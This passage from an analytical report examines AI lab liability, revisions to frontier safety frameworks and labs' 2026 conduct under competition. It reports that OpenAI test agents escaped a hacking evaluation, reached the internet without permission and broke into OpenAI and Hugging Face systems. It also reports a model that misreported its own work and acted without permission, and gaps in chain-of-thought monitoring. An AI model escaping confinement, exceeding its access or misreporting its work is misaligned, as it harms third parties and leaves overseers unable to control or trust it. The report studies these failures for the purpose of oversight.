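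| Date in January 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 | India orders X to fix the problem, and French ministers report it to prosecutors |
| 9 | X limits image requests to Grok in public posts to paying users |
| 10–11 | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 | Ofcom, the British media regulator, opens a formal investigation |
| 14 | California opens an investigation, and X says Grok will no longer edit photographs on X to put real people in revealing clothing |
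| 26 | The European Commission opens an investigation |

The first restriction cost xAI little and may even have increased subscription sales. xAI introduced the broader one only after two countries had blocked the service and Ofcom, which can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, had begun to investigate. Public anger was also growing, and US senators had asked Apple and Google to remove the apps from their stores, so the order of events alone doesn't show which threat worked.

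The details of the new policy provide better evidence. X said it would also block users from generating new images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only in places where they were illegal. The protection therefore varied with local law, although the company, the software and the public criticism were the same everywhere. When Reuters reporters tested Grok in mid and late January, it still sexualised photographs in response to most of their requests, including after they had said the people in them didn't consent.

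### Extending the method to larger harms

A company whose product has visibly hurt someone can be sued or shut out of markets. Several proposals would extend this pressure to rarer and larger disasters. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that operators of nuclear plants are liable for harm that other people cause if poor security made it possible. A similar rule for AI would give a lab a much stronger reason to protect its model weights. In the earlier theft example, the lab's expected loss was $4 million and the expected loss to strangers was $10 million. If the lab were fully liable for what the thief did, its expected loss would be $14 million.

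Liability can also weaken the excuse that everyone else has dropped a safeguard. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugboats had one, but the court still found the owner at fault because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. An AI lab that skips a cheap, effective test could be found at fault for the same reason, even if all its rivals skip it too.

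However, a firm can't pay more than it owns. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that the other leading AI firms cover the rest, each paying according to how risky it is. Friedman expects the firms to watch one another, share safety tools and agree on common standards, and suggests exempting such agreements from competition law.

Suppose five labs can each pay at most $20 billion, and one of them drops a safeguard, adding one percentage point to the chance of a $100 billion disaster. That lab's expected loss rises by $200 million with or without Friedman's rule, because the disaster would bankrupt it either way. Under the rule, the expected loss of each of the other four also rises by $200 million, so together they would gain up to $800 million by persuading it to keep the safeguard. The rule works through pressure from rivals, as INPO did, and does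 little to make the careless lab more careful on its own.

Making labs share the bill for each other's accidents could even make some of them less careful. If a rival's accident can bankrupt a lab, the lab gains less from preventing its own, just as the airline in Kunreuther and Heal's example gains less from screening its bags when its partner doesn't screen. Friedman worries more that firms will take risks because others share the bill, and proposes that the others pay only once the responsible firm has run out of money. Friedman also suggests basing each lab's share on computing power, model size and revenue, but a lab that adds months of testing changes none of these. INPO's insurer could charge careful nuclear plants less because inspectors had spent weeks inside them. To get similar discounts, AI labs would have to let competitors, or inspectors they trusted, see some of their most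 valuable secrets.

American nuclear law already has a version of this arrangement. After a large accident, reactor operators must contribute to a common fund that, together with ordinary insurance, would provide about $16 billion, and the law caps their liability at that amount. Friedman notes that Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, a thousand times as much, and an AI-assisted pandemic might be worse. Making every lab pay until it was bankrupt would raise far more than the nuclear fund, but victims of such a disaster would still bear most of the loss.

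Compulsory insurance would make a lab pay for some of the risk before anything went wrong, provided that insurers charged careless labs more. But in late 2025, the Financial Times reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Standard exclusions for generative AI became available in January 2026. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one source said the real figure was much lower. An exclusion leaves the cost with the company that uses AI, which gives a solvent company more reason to be careful but leaves victims with less compensation when losses exceed what the company can pay. If insurance were compulsory and nobody would sell it, labs would have to stop or the government would have to insure them.

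On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders. Under the state's main law of this kind, private plaintiffs can win court orders and refunds but not damages, so the suit wouldn't make the labs pay for the harm they might cause. If it succeeded, the labs could no longer decide for themselves whether to continue that development.

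Every method that takes effect only after harm occurs depends on someone discovering who caused it. If a terrorist gets help from an AI model running on a private computer, there may be no record of which model it was. Harm can also appear years later, after the managers who dropped the safeguard have collected their bonuses and left. Friedman acknowledges that shared liability would have little effect if courts rarely held firms responsible.

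Liability also gives a company a reason to hide what it knows. Kierans and colleagues argue that careful records can protect a responsible developer in court but can also prove that a careless one was at fault. British banks avoided paying for years partly because they didn't collect the complaints that would have proved their customers right. Requiring companies to publish safety frameworks and report incidents can make it harder for them to stay ignorant in this way. INPO got companies to be frank by keeping its grades secret from the public, so people living near a badly graded plant had no way to find out. It did show the grades to the companies' rivals and their insurer, and it warned the regulator about serious problems.

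## What AI labs promised and how the promises changed

Courts usually make a company pay only after someone has been hurt. AI companies have promised to take precautions before that happens, mostly in safety frameworks, where a lab sets out which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and by 2025 twelve companies had one. Each company can rewrite its own framework, so successive versions show which promises it is still willing to make as its rivals catch up, but not whether it keeps them.

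Most of the promises take an if-then form. For example, if tests show that a model could give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, the lab must have strong enough security and misuse filters before it releases the model.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The table sorts four kinds of promise by who they mainly protect.

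| Promise | Example | Mainly protects | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | Encrypting the weights and limiting which staff can reach them | The deployer | 0–74% |
| Limiting misuse | Filtering requests and watching for suspicious users | Third parties | 10–40% |
| Pausing | Stopping development until the protections are ready | Everyone, rivals included | At most 50% |
| Reporting | Publishing test results and warning governments about dangerous models | Third parties and rivals | 0–77% |

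The best security promises were much more precise than the best misuse promises. The top security score, 74%, went to Amazon, which described its security over nearly three pages and named the encryption standards it uses. Amazon runs a huge cloud computing business and had worked out these procedures long before it trained large AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 40% on both security and misuse. We would expect the gap between the best scores if companies care more about their own losses, but a difference in experience would produce the same gap even if they cared equally about both. Stelling and colleagues suggest that security teams can borrow established methods, while nobody has much experience of stopping the misuse of AI models.

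OpenAI required independent security audits for models with "High" capability, its second-highest risk level, but left itself free to decide whether outsiders would test its misuse safeguards. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found promises to secure model weights in 11 frameworks but thresholds for dangerous capabilities in only 9. At least two companies therefore promised to secure their weights without saying which capabilities would make a model too dangerous. This fits the idea that companies protect themselves first, although a company with weaker models may not expect them to reach dangerous capabilities soon.

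A company can also more easily make a promise it never expects to have to keep. On 16 of the 65 criteria, none of the five leading developers had the top score. For example, G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, scored 90% for promising yearly external audits. Stelling and colleagues point out that companies further from the frontier may be under less pressure to carry out what they publish, which makes ambitious promises easier.

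### How the wording changed

Only two companies revised their frameworks in time for Stelling and colleagues to compare versions in detail. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies. Zhu looked for each older commitment's counterpart in the newer version and counted a change as material if it altered the commitment's scope or trigger, who had to act, how firm the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but moving a sentence to another section isn't.

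Zhu traced 710 commitments this way. About 230 stayed the same, 306 changed and 174 were new. Of the 306 that changed, 75% had been weakened, removed or moved to another document (95% confidence interval 70 to 80%). Companies weakened about 43% of all the commitments in the older versions and strengthened about 14%.

The 75% excludes new commitments, 57 of which come from Meta's 2026 revision. It also gives every change the same weight, so Microsoft's decision to review its framework every twelve months instead of every six counts as much as the removal of a pledge to pause. When a change made a commitment stronger in one way and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as a weakening. Leaving out these mixed cases lowers the figure to 70%.

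Anthropic accounts for 103 of the 230 weakenings. In the two Anthropic revisions that Zhu traced, 82% and 93% of the changed commitments got weaker. Without Anthropic, the overall share of changed commitments that got weaker falls to 67%. Stelling and colleagues also gave Anthropic the highest overall score, so it had more detailed promises to weaken than most labs. In their 2026 revisions, Meta and Google DeepMind strengthened more existing commitments than they weakened.

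Zhu also checked whether readers could learn about each change from the company's own changelog or announcement. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. In the other eight pairs, companies did not clearly announce 64% of 392 material changes (95% confidence interval 59 to 69%). They didn't mention 30% of the changes at all, and for another 34% they mentioned the subject without explaining what had changed or in which direction. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one threshold as AI progress speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. It dropped the number and replaced the 2020–2024 baseline with "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

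Companies did not clearly announce 70% of the changes that weakened their promises, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened them. They may have wanted to hide bad news, or the people who wrote the changelogs may have been more interested in the new measures they had designed. The difference almost disappears if we count only the changes that companies didn't mention at all (33% of those that weakened promises and 30% of those that strengthened them).

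To compare promises that protect the company itself with promises that protect others, we would want to know how often companies weakened each kind. Zhu coded security, mitigation and governance separately, but the paper's tables give only the number of material changes in each category and how often companies announced them clearly. The coding sheet released with the paper records the direction of each change, so other researchers could calculate how often companies weakened promises in each category.

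| Type of commitment | Material changes, including additions | Changes with a company account | Not clearly announced | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 34 | 29 | 55% | 38–72% |
| Mitigation, such as misuse filters | 69 | 34 | 71% | 54–83% |
| Governance | 86 | 67 | 78% | 66–86% |
| Disclosure of tests and results | 47 | 42 | 69% | 54–81% |
| Consequences of a test result, such as a pause | 60 | 57 | 53% | 40–65% |

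Companies announced changes to security somewhat more clearly than changes to mitigation (24 of 34 versus 16 of 29), but the numbers are small and the confidence intervals overlap widely. Zhu draws no conclusion from the difference. The table also doesn't give the number of security commitments that stayed the same, so it can't show that companies left security alone.

The categories don't match the question perfectly either. Anthropic once promised to delete a model's weights if it couldn't protect them adequately. This is a security pledge in the ordinary sense, but it protects others while the lab loses its model, because deletion would prevent a thief from using the model against strangers. Zhu coded the pledge as a consequence of a test result.

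A system based on Anthropic's Claude made the first pass at coding all 710 commitments. Zhu then reviewed 244 individually and accepted the other 466 after a spot check of 45 led to one change. Zhu also re-examined 249 commitments for which three more AI runs had produced at least one different code. No one else coded the commitments independently, and models from the same family could share mistakes, including any bias about the company that made them.

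The finding on weakening looks more reliable than the one on announcements. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the AI runs agreed with the final codes at about 0.92 on how a commitment had changed, but only about 0.7 on whether the company had announced the change. The re-examination lowered the share of changes that weakened a commitment from 77% to 75%, but it cut the share that companies hadn't mentioned at all from 53% to 30%.

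### Promises to pause

Pause pledges are likely to be among the first promises to weaken, because a lab that pauses bears the full burden of protecting everyone. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases whenever it couldn't meet the safety requirements for more capable models. In October 2024 it softened this promise, saying that if it couldn't immediately put the necessary safeguards in place, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", using faster or simpler measures if they gave the same level of assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's account. Anthropic still promised to pause the training of comparable or stronger models until its security was good enough.

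On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed that promise and its promise to delete weights. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, the new policy was to delay development as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The promise to delay applies when Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

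Anthropic publicly explained, in passages that Zhu reproduces, that it wanted to restructure its policy before its models reached the higher capability levels. It would make "more realistic unilateral commitments that are difficult but still achievable in the current environment". It turned stricter measures into recommendations for the whole industry because it believed companies had to deal with those risks together.

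A lab reasons this way when it expects a rival to run the same risk soon anyway. The new wording limits the promise to the situation where a pause would hurt the company least and could do the most good. But Anthropic itself judges whether it still has a significant lead, and a company that wants to continue has a reason to think its rivals are close.

The change in wording doesn't show that Anthropic would have paused under the old version, or that the company had stopped making sacrifices for others. Axios notes that Anthropic was refusing at the time to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and that the Defense Department had responded by cutting its use of Claude.

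OpenAI had already announced in its changelog in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a system with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and still keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. If it does, it could weaken its safeguards in response to a careless rival, but not to the rival's level.

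Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, read the same document more harshly. They found that OpenAI prioritized testing in only three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Even there, its chief executive could make decisions without the company's safety advisers or reject their recommendations. They conclude that the framework doesn't strictly require any test, partly because it is only a document. By that standard, no company's voluntary policy could guarantee anything. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for board oversight, because a committee of directors can review the chief executive's decisions and the board can reverse them.

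Other labs now also judge their models partly by what competitors do. In September 2025, Google DeepMind allowed its staff to consider how much a model would add to the risk that competitors' models already posed. Meta's threshold depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a dangerous ability could stop counting once another company's model had it. Stelling and colleagues warn that such rules can lower standards across the industry, because each company that relaxes its safeguards raises the level of risk against which the others are compared. By contrast, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they cite, argues that fixed thresholds would put careful companies at a disadvantage.

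In April 2026, Meta changed its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The practical difference may be smaller than it sounds, because the old version also told staff to reduce the risk to a moderate level, and the new one forbids external release without strong evidence that the safeguards do this. Zhu classified the change as mixed and therefore counted it as a weakening.

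In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with catastrophic risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or removed earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that they called this "moving the goalposts". The seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C.

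The reviewers relied mainly on public documents, and only five of the nine companies completed the institute's survey. Axios notes that the panel included prominent critics of the industry, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Mistral, a French company that received a failing grade, objected that the method penalises developers who publish their model weights. It argued that its customers can add the safety controls they need and that open models allow independent scrutiny.

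These criticisms matter more for the grades than for the finding on pauses, which anyone can check against the frameworks. The finding is well supported for Anthropic. For OpenAI, "weakened" is more accurate than "removed", because OpenAI still promised in its April 2025 framework to halt development at the "Critical" level until it had adequate safeguards.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also credits the leading companies with publishing fuller frameworks, and Anthropic with promising third-party audits. But it describes the frameworks as having "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. A company can therefore add many new procedures while keeping more freedom to continue developing its models.

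### Promises to protect model weights

The promises that labs weakened include at least one about security, which protects the labs themselves. Anthropic's framework required stronger security, called ASL-3, for models that could substantially help someone make chemical or biological weapons. On 14 May 2025, the company narrowed this standard so that it no longer had to protect these models from theft by employees with access to systems that process the weights. Eight days later, it launched Claude Opus 4 and announced that it had put ASL-3 protections in place for the model.

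Anthropic described the change as minor. A critic complained that nobody outside the company knew how many employees had this access or which systems counted. Stopping a determined insider is very difficult because some staff need to work with the weights, so Anthropic may have concluded that the original standard was unrealistic. But the timing also let it avoid either missing its own standard or delaying the model.

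An employee who stole the model weights would be taking one of Anthropic's most valuable assets, yet the company still lowered its security standard. Meeting that standard had become a condition for release, so it could delay a model just as a pledge to pause could. Anthropic changed its promise, but there is no evidence that it weakened its actual security. It said that its new protections included more than 100 security controls, such as limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights.

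Zhu's main figures don't include this change because they don't cover that pair of versions. A careful reader could have found it, since Anthropic had published a marked-up copy showing every edit. The company has published such copies for five revisions, including this one, but not for its largest, in February 2026. In that revision, it also removed a detailed plan for security audits by independent experts. A companion document covers this more vaguely, saying that the company regularly tests its controls and has them independently reviewed. Anthropic's account of the revision didn't mention the move.

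OpenAI's practice appears to have moved in the opposite direction. In January 2025, it said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have used its models' answers to train a competing model, a method called distillation. That July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had since tightened its security by restricting which employees could discuss or see sensitive projects, putting fingerprint scanners on some rooms, keeping some technology on offline computers and blocking outside connections by default. OpenAI adopted these measures even though they took up staff time and made collaboration harder, and no law required them.

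This is what we would expect from a company protecting itself. It also shows how little a framework may reveal about a company's security. Three months before the report, OpenAI had published the framework that Stelling and colleagues scored at only 10% for stating what level of security would be sufficient. The Financial Times relied on people familiar with the changes, so outsiders can't tell how well the measures work. Most of the measures wouldn't stop distillation, because a rival can collect a model's answers through an ordinary customer account without access to its weights.

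*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the US government from 2023 onwards. Protecting model weights had the lowest average score, 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it. The scores were based on what companies had publicly disclosed, so a company that guards its weights carefully but doesn't say how would score zero. Secrecy about security can also make theft harder, which gives companies a reason not to disclose. A low score could therefore mean poor protection, good protection that the company keeps quiet about, or anything in between.

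The same problem affects comparisons between promises about security and promises about misuse. Anyone can test a chatbot's filters by asking it forbidden questions, but outsiders can't safely test its security by trying to steal its weights. Companies therefore have more reason to describe their filters publicly than their security measures. An independent auditor who could inspect both would provide much better evidence than the published text.

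### Laws on revising frameworks

Some promises to report have become legal duties. Since 1 January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. If a developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if they pose an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Theft of model weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. The law therefore focuses on harm to other people and leaves developers to handle their own commercial losses.

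A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The threat of a fine makes published promises more serious, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. The fine is small compared with what a leading lab might gain from an early release. In a hypothetical case where skipping a promised test brought in $20 million in extra sales, a lab that was sure to be fined $1 million would still gain $19 million, unless the violation also damaged its reputation or led to other penalties.

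The European Union requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. They can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires a safety framework that meets certain criteria. Signatories must update their framework at least once a year and give each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, so regulators may learn more than the public does.

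Zhu argues that both sets of rules require the wrong explanation, because a company can justify its new framework at length without telling readers which promises it has dropped. Anthropic published thousands of words in its February 2026 announcement but did not clearly announce two thirds of the material changes. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Clearer announcements were more closely associated with the number of separate items in an account than with its length, though eight pairs of versions are too few to establish this firmly.

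There is little sign yet that California's law has improved the announcements. Companies failed to clearly announce 60% of material changes in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after it. There is also no sign of a rush to weaken commitments, since the share of changed commitments that got weaker fell from 78% to 72%. Both comparisons are weak evidence about the law because the mix of companies differed between the two periods. Anthropic has since added a changelog to the separate document it uses to comply with these rules, but it has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers can't check the changelog against the old text.

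On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, the accord commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits but includes no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. Without such a limit, the accord doesn't slow the race in Gan's model. Audits are easier for labs to accept than a pause because labs can keep developing AI while being audited.

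The audits could still protect third parties if they find faults that the labs then fix. They could also provide evidence of what labs do in practice, which the frameworks lack, especially on security, where an auditor can inspect what a company won't publish. Their usefulness depends largely on who chooses the auditors and who sees their reports. A signatory that ignores an auditor's warning breaks a voluntary promise but faces no penalty under the accord.

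## What AI labs did under competition

In 2026, AI labs had to choose several times between a safeguard and something else they wanted, such as an early release or an accurate test. Some of these choices are now public, mostly through the labs' own accounts. These choices provide evidence of how the labs act, which the published frameworks can't.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test of their hacking skills and broke into OpenAI's own systems as well as Hugging Face's. OpenAI's technical report and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describe what the models reached.

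| Who suffered the breach | What the agents reached |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 956 stored secrets, such as credentials for its security software, and administrator control of a group of research computers |
| Hugging Face | 41 production servers, on which the agents ran their own code, plus credentials, some internal data and four private collections of code |
| Others | Software that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform, and accounts on several other services |

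Isolating and monitoring test systems therefore protects the lab that runs the tests, yet OpenAI had neglected some of this protection. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists safeguards that its customers' models had and the tested models lacked: filters that block dangerous hacking, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives, and an automatic review of each agent's actions. The company also had not extended its chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, to these tests.

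OpenAI had a good reason to leave off the filters, because it wanted to know what its models could do at their most dangerous and filters would have made them look less capable. That reason doesn't apply to the monitors, which can raise an alarm without changing what the model can do. OpenAI estimates that its August monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had improved its monitors with hindsight while investigating the incident.

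OpenAI also had several chances to act earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with others and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June, a security tool reported suspicious activity. The staff on call traced it to the hacking test but advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents overloaded an internal service until it stopped working. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents entered Hugging Face's systems four days later.

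OpenAI responded more strongly to the outage than to the earlier warnings, perhaps because the outage disrupted its own work. It was slower to notice the harm to others. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems until 13 July, but OpenAI discovered this only on 20 July, after an alert about credentials on its own network. By then Hugging Face had found and announced the intrusion. A lab that watches mainly its own systems can miss damage elsewhere, even when the same safeguard would have protected both the lab and others.

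There is no public evidence that OpenAI left the tests unmonitored to keep up with a rival. It had concentrated its monitors on internal coding agents and its most advanced training runs because it considered those riskier. Like many network operators without inbound filters, it seems to have underestimated the danger to itself. The computing power that monitoring requires may also have played a part. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the figure for the company's new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it monitors, which is a lot for a lab short of chips.

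Outside experts differed over how careless OpenAI had been. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta. Saxe considered such tests normal but thought OpenAI should probably have completely isolated the test environment. Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor, was surprised that the company had only just begun to monitor an agent's whole sequence of actions. By late August, Anthropic and Meta had said that their models, too, had hacked real systems during testing.

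After the incident, OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research computers where they could execute code or use internet tools, then allowed this work to resume in stages. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a very serious alert is false. The company has also strengthened the isolation of its test systems and is writing clearer rules about who can stop a run.

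In its first public account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) accepted that the new controls came "at the cost of research velocity". The company had suffered enough damage to have a selfish reason for the controls. But senators were also demanding answers, and OpenAI had damaged a partner's systems, so its response doesn't show what self-interest alone would have achieved.

### Models and training runs that labs held back

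In the Hugging Face incident, a lab neglected a safeguard that protected its own interests. In other cases from 2026, labs gave up time or sales partly to protect other people.

| Decision | Who mainly benefits | Cost to the lab | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits access to its Mythos models from February to June | People whose software attackers could break into | Part of its lead over rivals | General release in June with stronger safeguards |
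| Anthropic keeps strict filters on biology | Possible victims of a biological attack | Annoyed scientists, and rivals who advertise looser filters | Filters in place as of October |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and its largest run for longer | OpenAI and outsiders | Delayed research and extra engineering work | Largest run restarts on 28 August |
| OpenAI delays its GPT-6 Astra model | Possible victims of cyberattacks | An unknown number of weeks | Phased release from 3 September |
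| OpenAI drops GPT-6.1 Astra | Its customers, and outsiders | A more capable model that was almost ready | OpenAI turns to later models |

The two Anthropic decisions come from a list of nine that Amodei posted on X in October. He said all nine had hurt the company commercially but made AI safer. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February. Until June, it offered them only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence, who could look for weaknesses before attackers had the same tool. Amodei wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, so defenders had only a limited time to prepare.

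This is good evidence that a lab will sometimes delay a product to protect strangers, but the size of the sacrifice is Amodei's own estimate. The delay may have hurt Anthropic's sales more than its research, because a lab can keep using a model internally while customers wait. The decision also fits Anthropic's February policy of delaying only while it had a significant lead. A lab with a rival one week behind would be under much more pressure to release.

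The biological filters are a harder test because they continue to put Anthropic at a disadvantage after release. Amodei said that biologists joked about how strict they were and that rivals sometimes used them as a selling point against the company. He also said Anthropic had blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons. The commercial cost may be modest, though. In early 2026, software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' actions through Anthropic's public developer interface, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. A filter that annoys biologists probably affects few of these customers. A filter that interfered with ordinary programming would provide stronger evidence.

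Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised Anthropic for something else, its response to the backlash against a leaked draft of an AI safety bill. Calvin wrote that the company was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of the criticism better. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the draft was stronger than an existing federal proposal in some ways and weaker in others. It would also have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz wasn't sure it was better than no bill. A company can therefore sacrifice sales to protect the public while promoting a law that might leave the public less protected.

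After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems. Around the same time, on 7 August, it decided that its unreleased Astra model might have reached "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading lab had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability.

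OpenAI's two-week training pause was the first time it had paused any development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). By pausing, OpenAI kept at least part of its promise to pause at the Critical level, but it continued some training and tests on Astra that already met its stricter requirements. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but it wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused training after the Hugging Face incident to harden its systems. Both accounts can be true, and if they are, the pause partly served to protect OpenAI from its own models.

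Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, didn't join the pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might make a pause necessary. Anthropic may have been right, but it also stood to benefit from continuing while OpenAI waited. Outsiders had little way to check whether its view was accurate or self-serving.

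OpenAI kept competing despite the pause. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the company began releasing Astra on 3 September, initially to businesses so that they could fix weaknesses, and said the model surpassed Anthropic's best. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. In the company's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI accepted some annoyance to customers for a safeguard that mostly protects others, though it hoped to reduce that annoyance over time.

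On 28 September, a day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as CNA reported in *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Zeff's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and that it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission or used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

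Customers would have noticed some of these faults. An agent that claims to have tested a program when it hasn't is a bad product, and one that exceeds its instructions can damage its user's files. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to withhold the model, as well as the aim of protecting outsiders. Few customers would miss a filter on pathogens, so this decision is weaker evidence of how labs treat such filters than headlines about "safety" suggest.

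Labs can restrict a model most easily when only their own staff use it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company stopped its staff from using a model built for very long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. The company restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring. No customer was waiting for the model, and OpenAI's own systems were the most exposed to its failures.

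### Which cases become public

These cases aren't a representative sample of what labs do, because Amodei chose nine decisions that supported his argument. A list of occasions when Anthropic put speed first would be just as relevant. Announcing a pause can also help a company. On 12 September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division and the chair of Google DeepMind all endorsed slower development within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, suggests that this may have been their only way to avoid harsher rules from Congress. David Sacks, a former White House official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said their statements would otherwise look like an attempt to shape regulation in their favour.

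Accidents also become public unevenly. Hugging Face had a security team that detected the intrusion, while a small business might never have noticed. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought OpenAI was lucky that its models had hit another AI company instead of ordinary people. Drudge Retort's *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns* (2026) quotes a BBC report that mentions other incidents involving OpenAI's models from June that became public only in late September.

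An accident that harms only the lab is even easier to keep quiet. Without Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI might have treated the theft of its 956 secrets as an internal matter. Public cases therefore probably understate how often labs fail to protect themselves. They also leave out harm to outsiders who don't know an AI system was involved, so it is hard to tell which kind of safeguard fails more often. Independent investigators can fill some of the gaps. OpenAI let the research organisations METR and Redwood Research study the models' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident and publish their own findings, but only after the incident had become famous.

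### Users who switch off permission prompts

There is much more data on the labs' customers, because a lab can count what millions of them do. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user by default to approve each action, mainly to protect the user.

Many users turn off approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent do everything without approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had reached 750 sessions. The analysis covered users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have disliked the prompts from the start. The increase therefore doesn't prove that individuals became less careful with experience.

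Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic thinks they had stopped checking every action in advance and instead stepped in when something went wrong. This works only if they are watching and the mistake is reversible. Among agents that used Anthropic's public interface for developers, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, although Claude classified the actions and couldn't see everything the agents were connected to. For many users, switching off the prompts may have been a reasonable risk.

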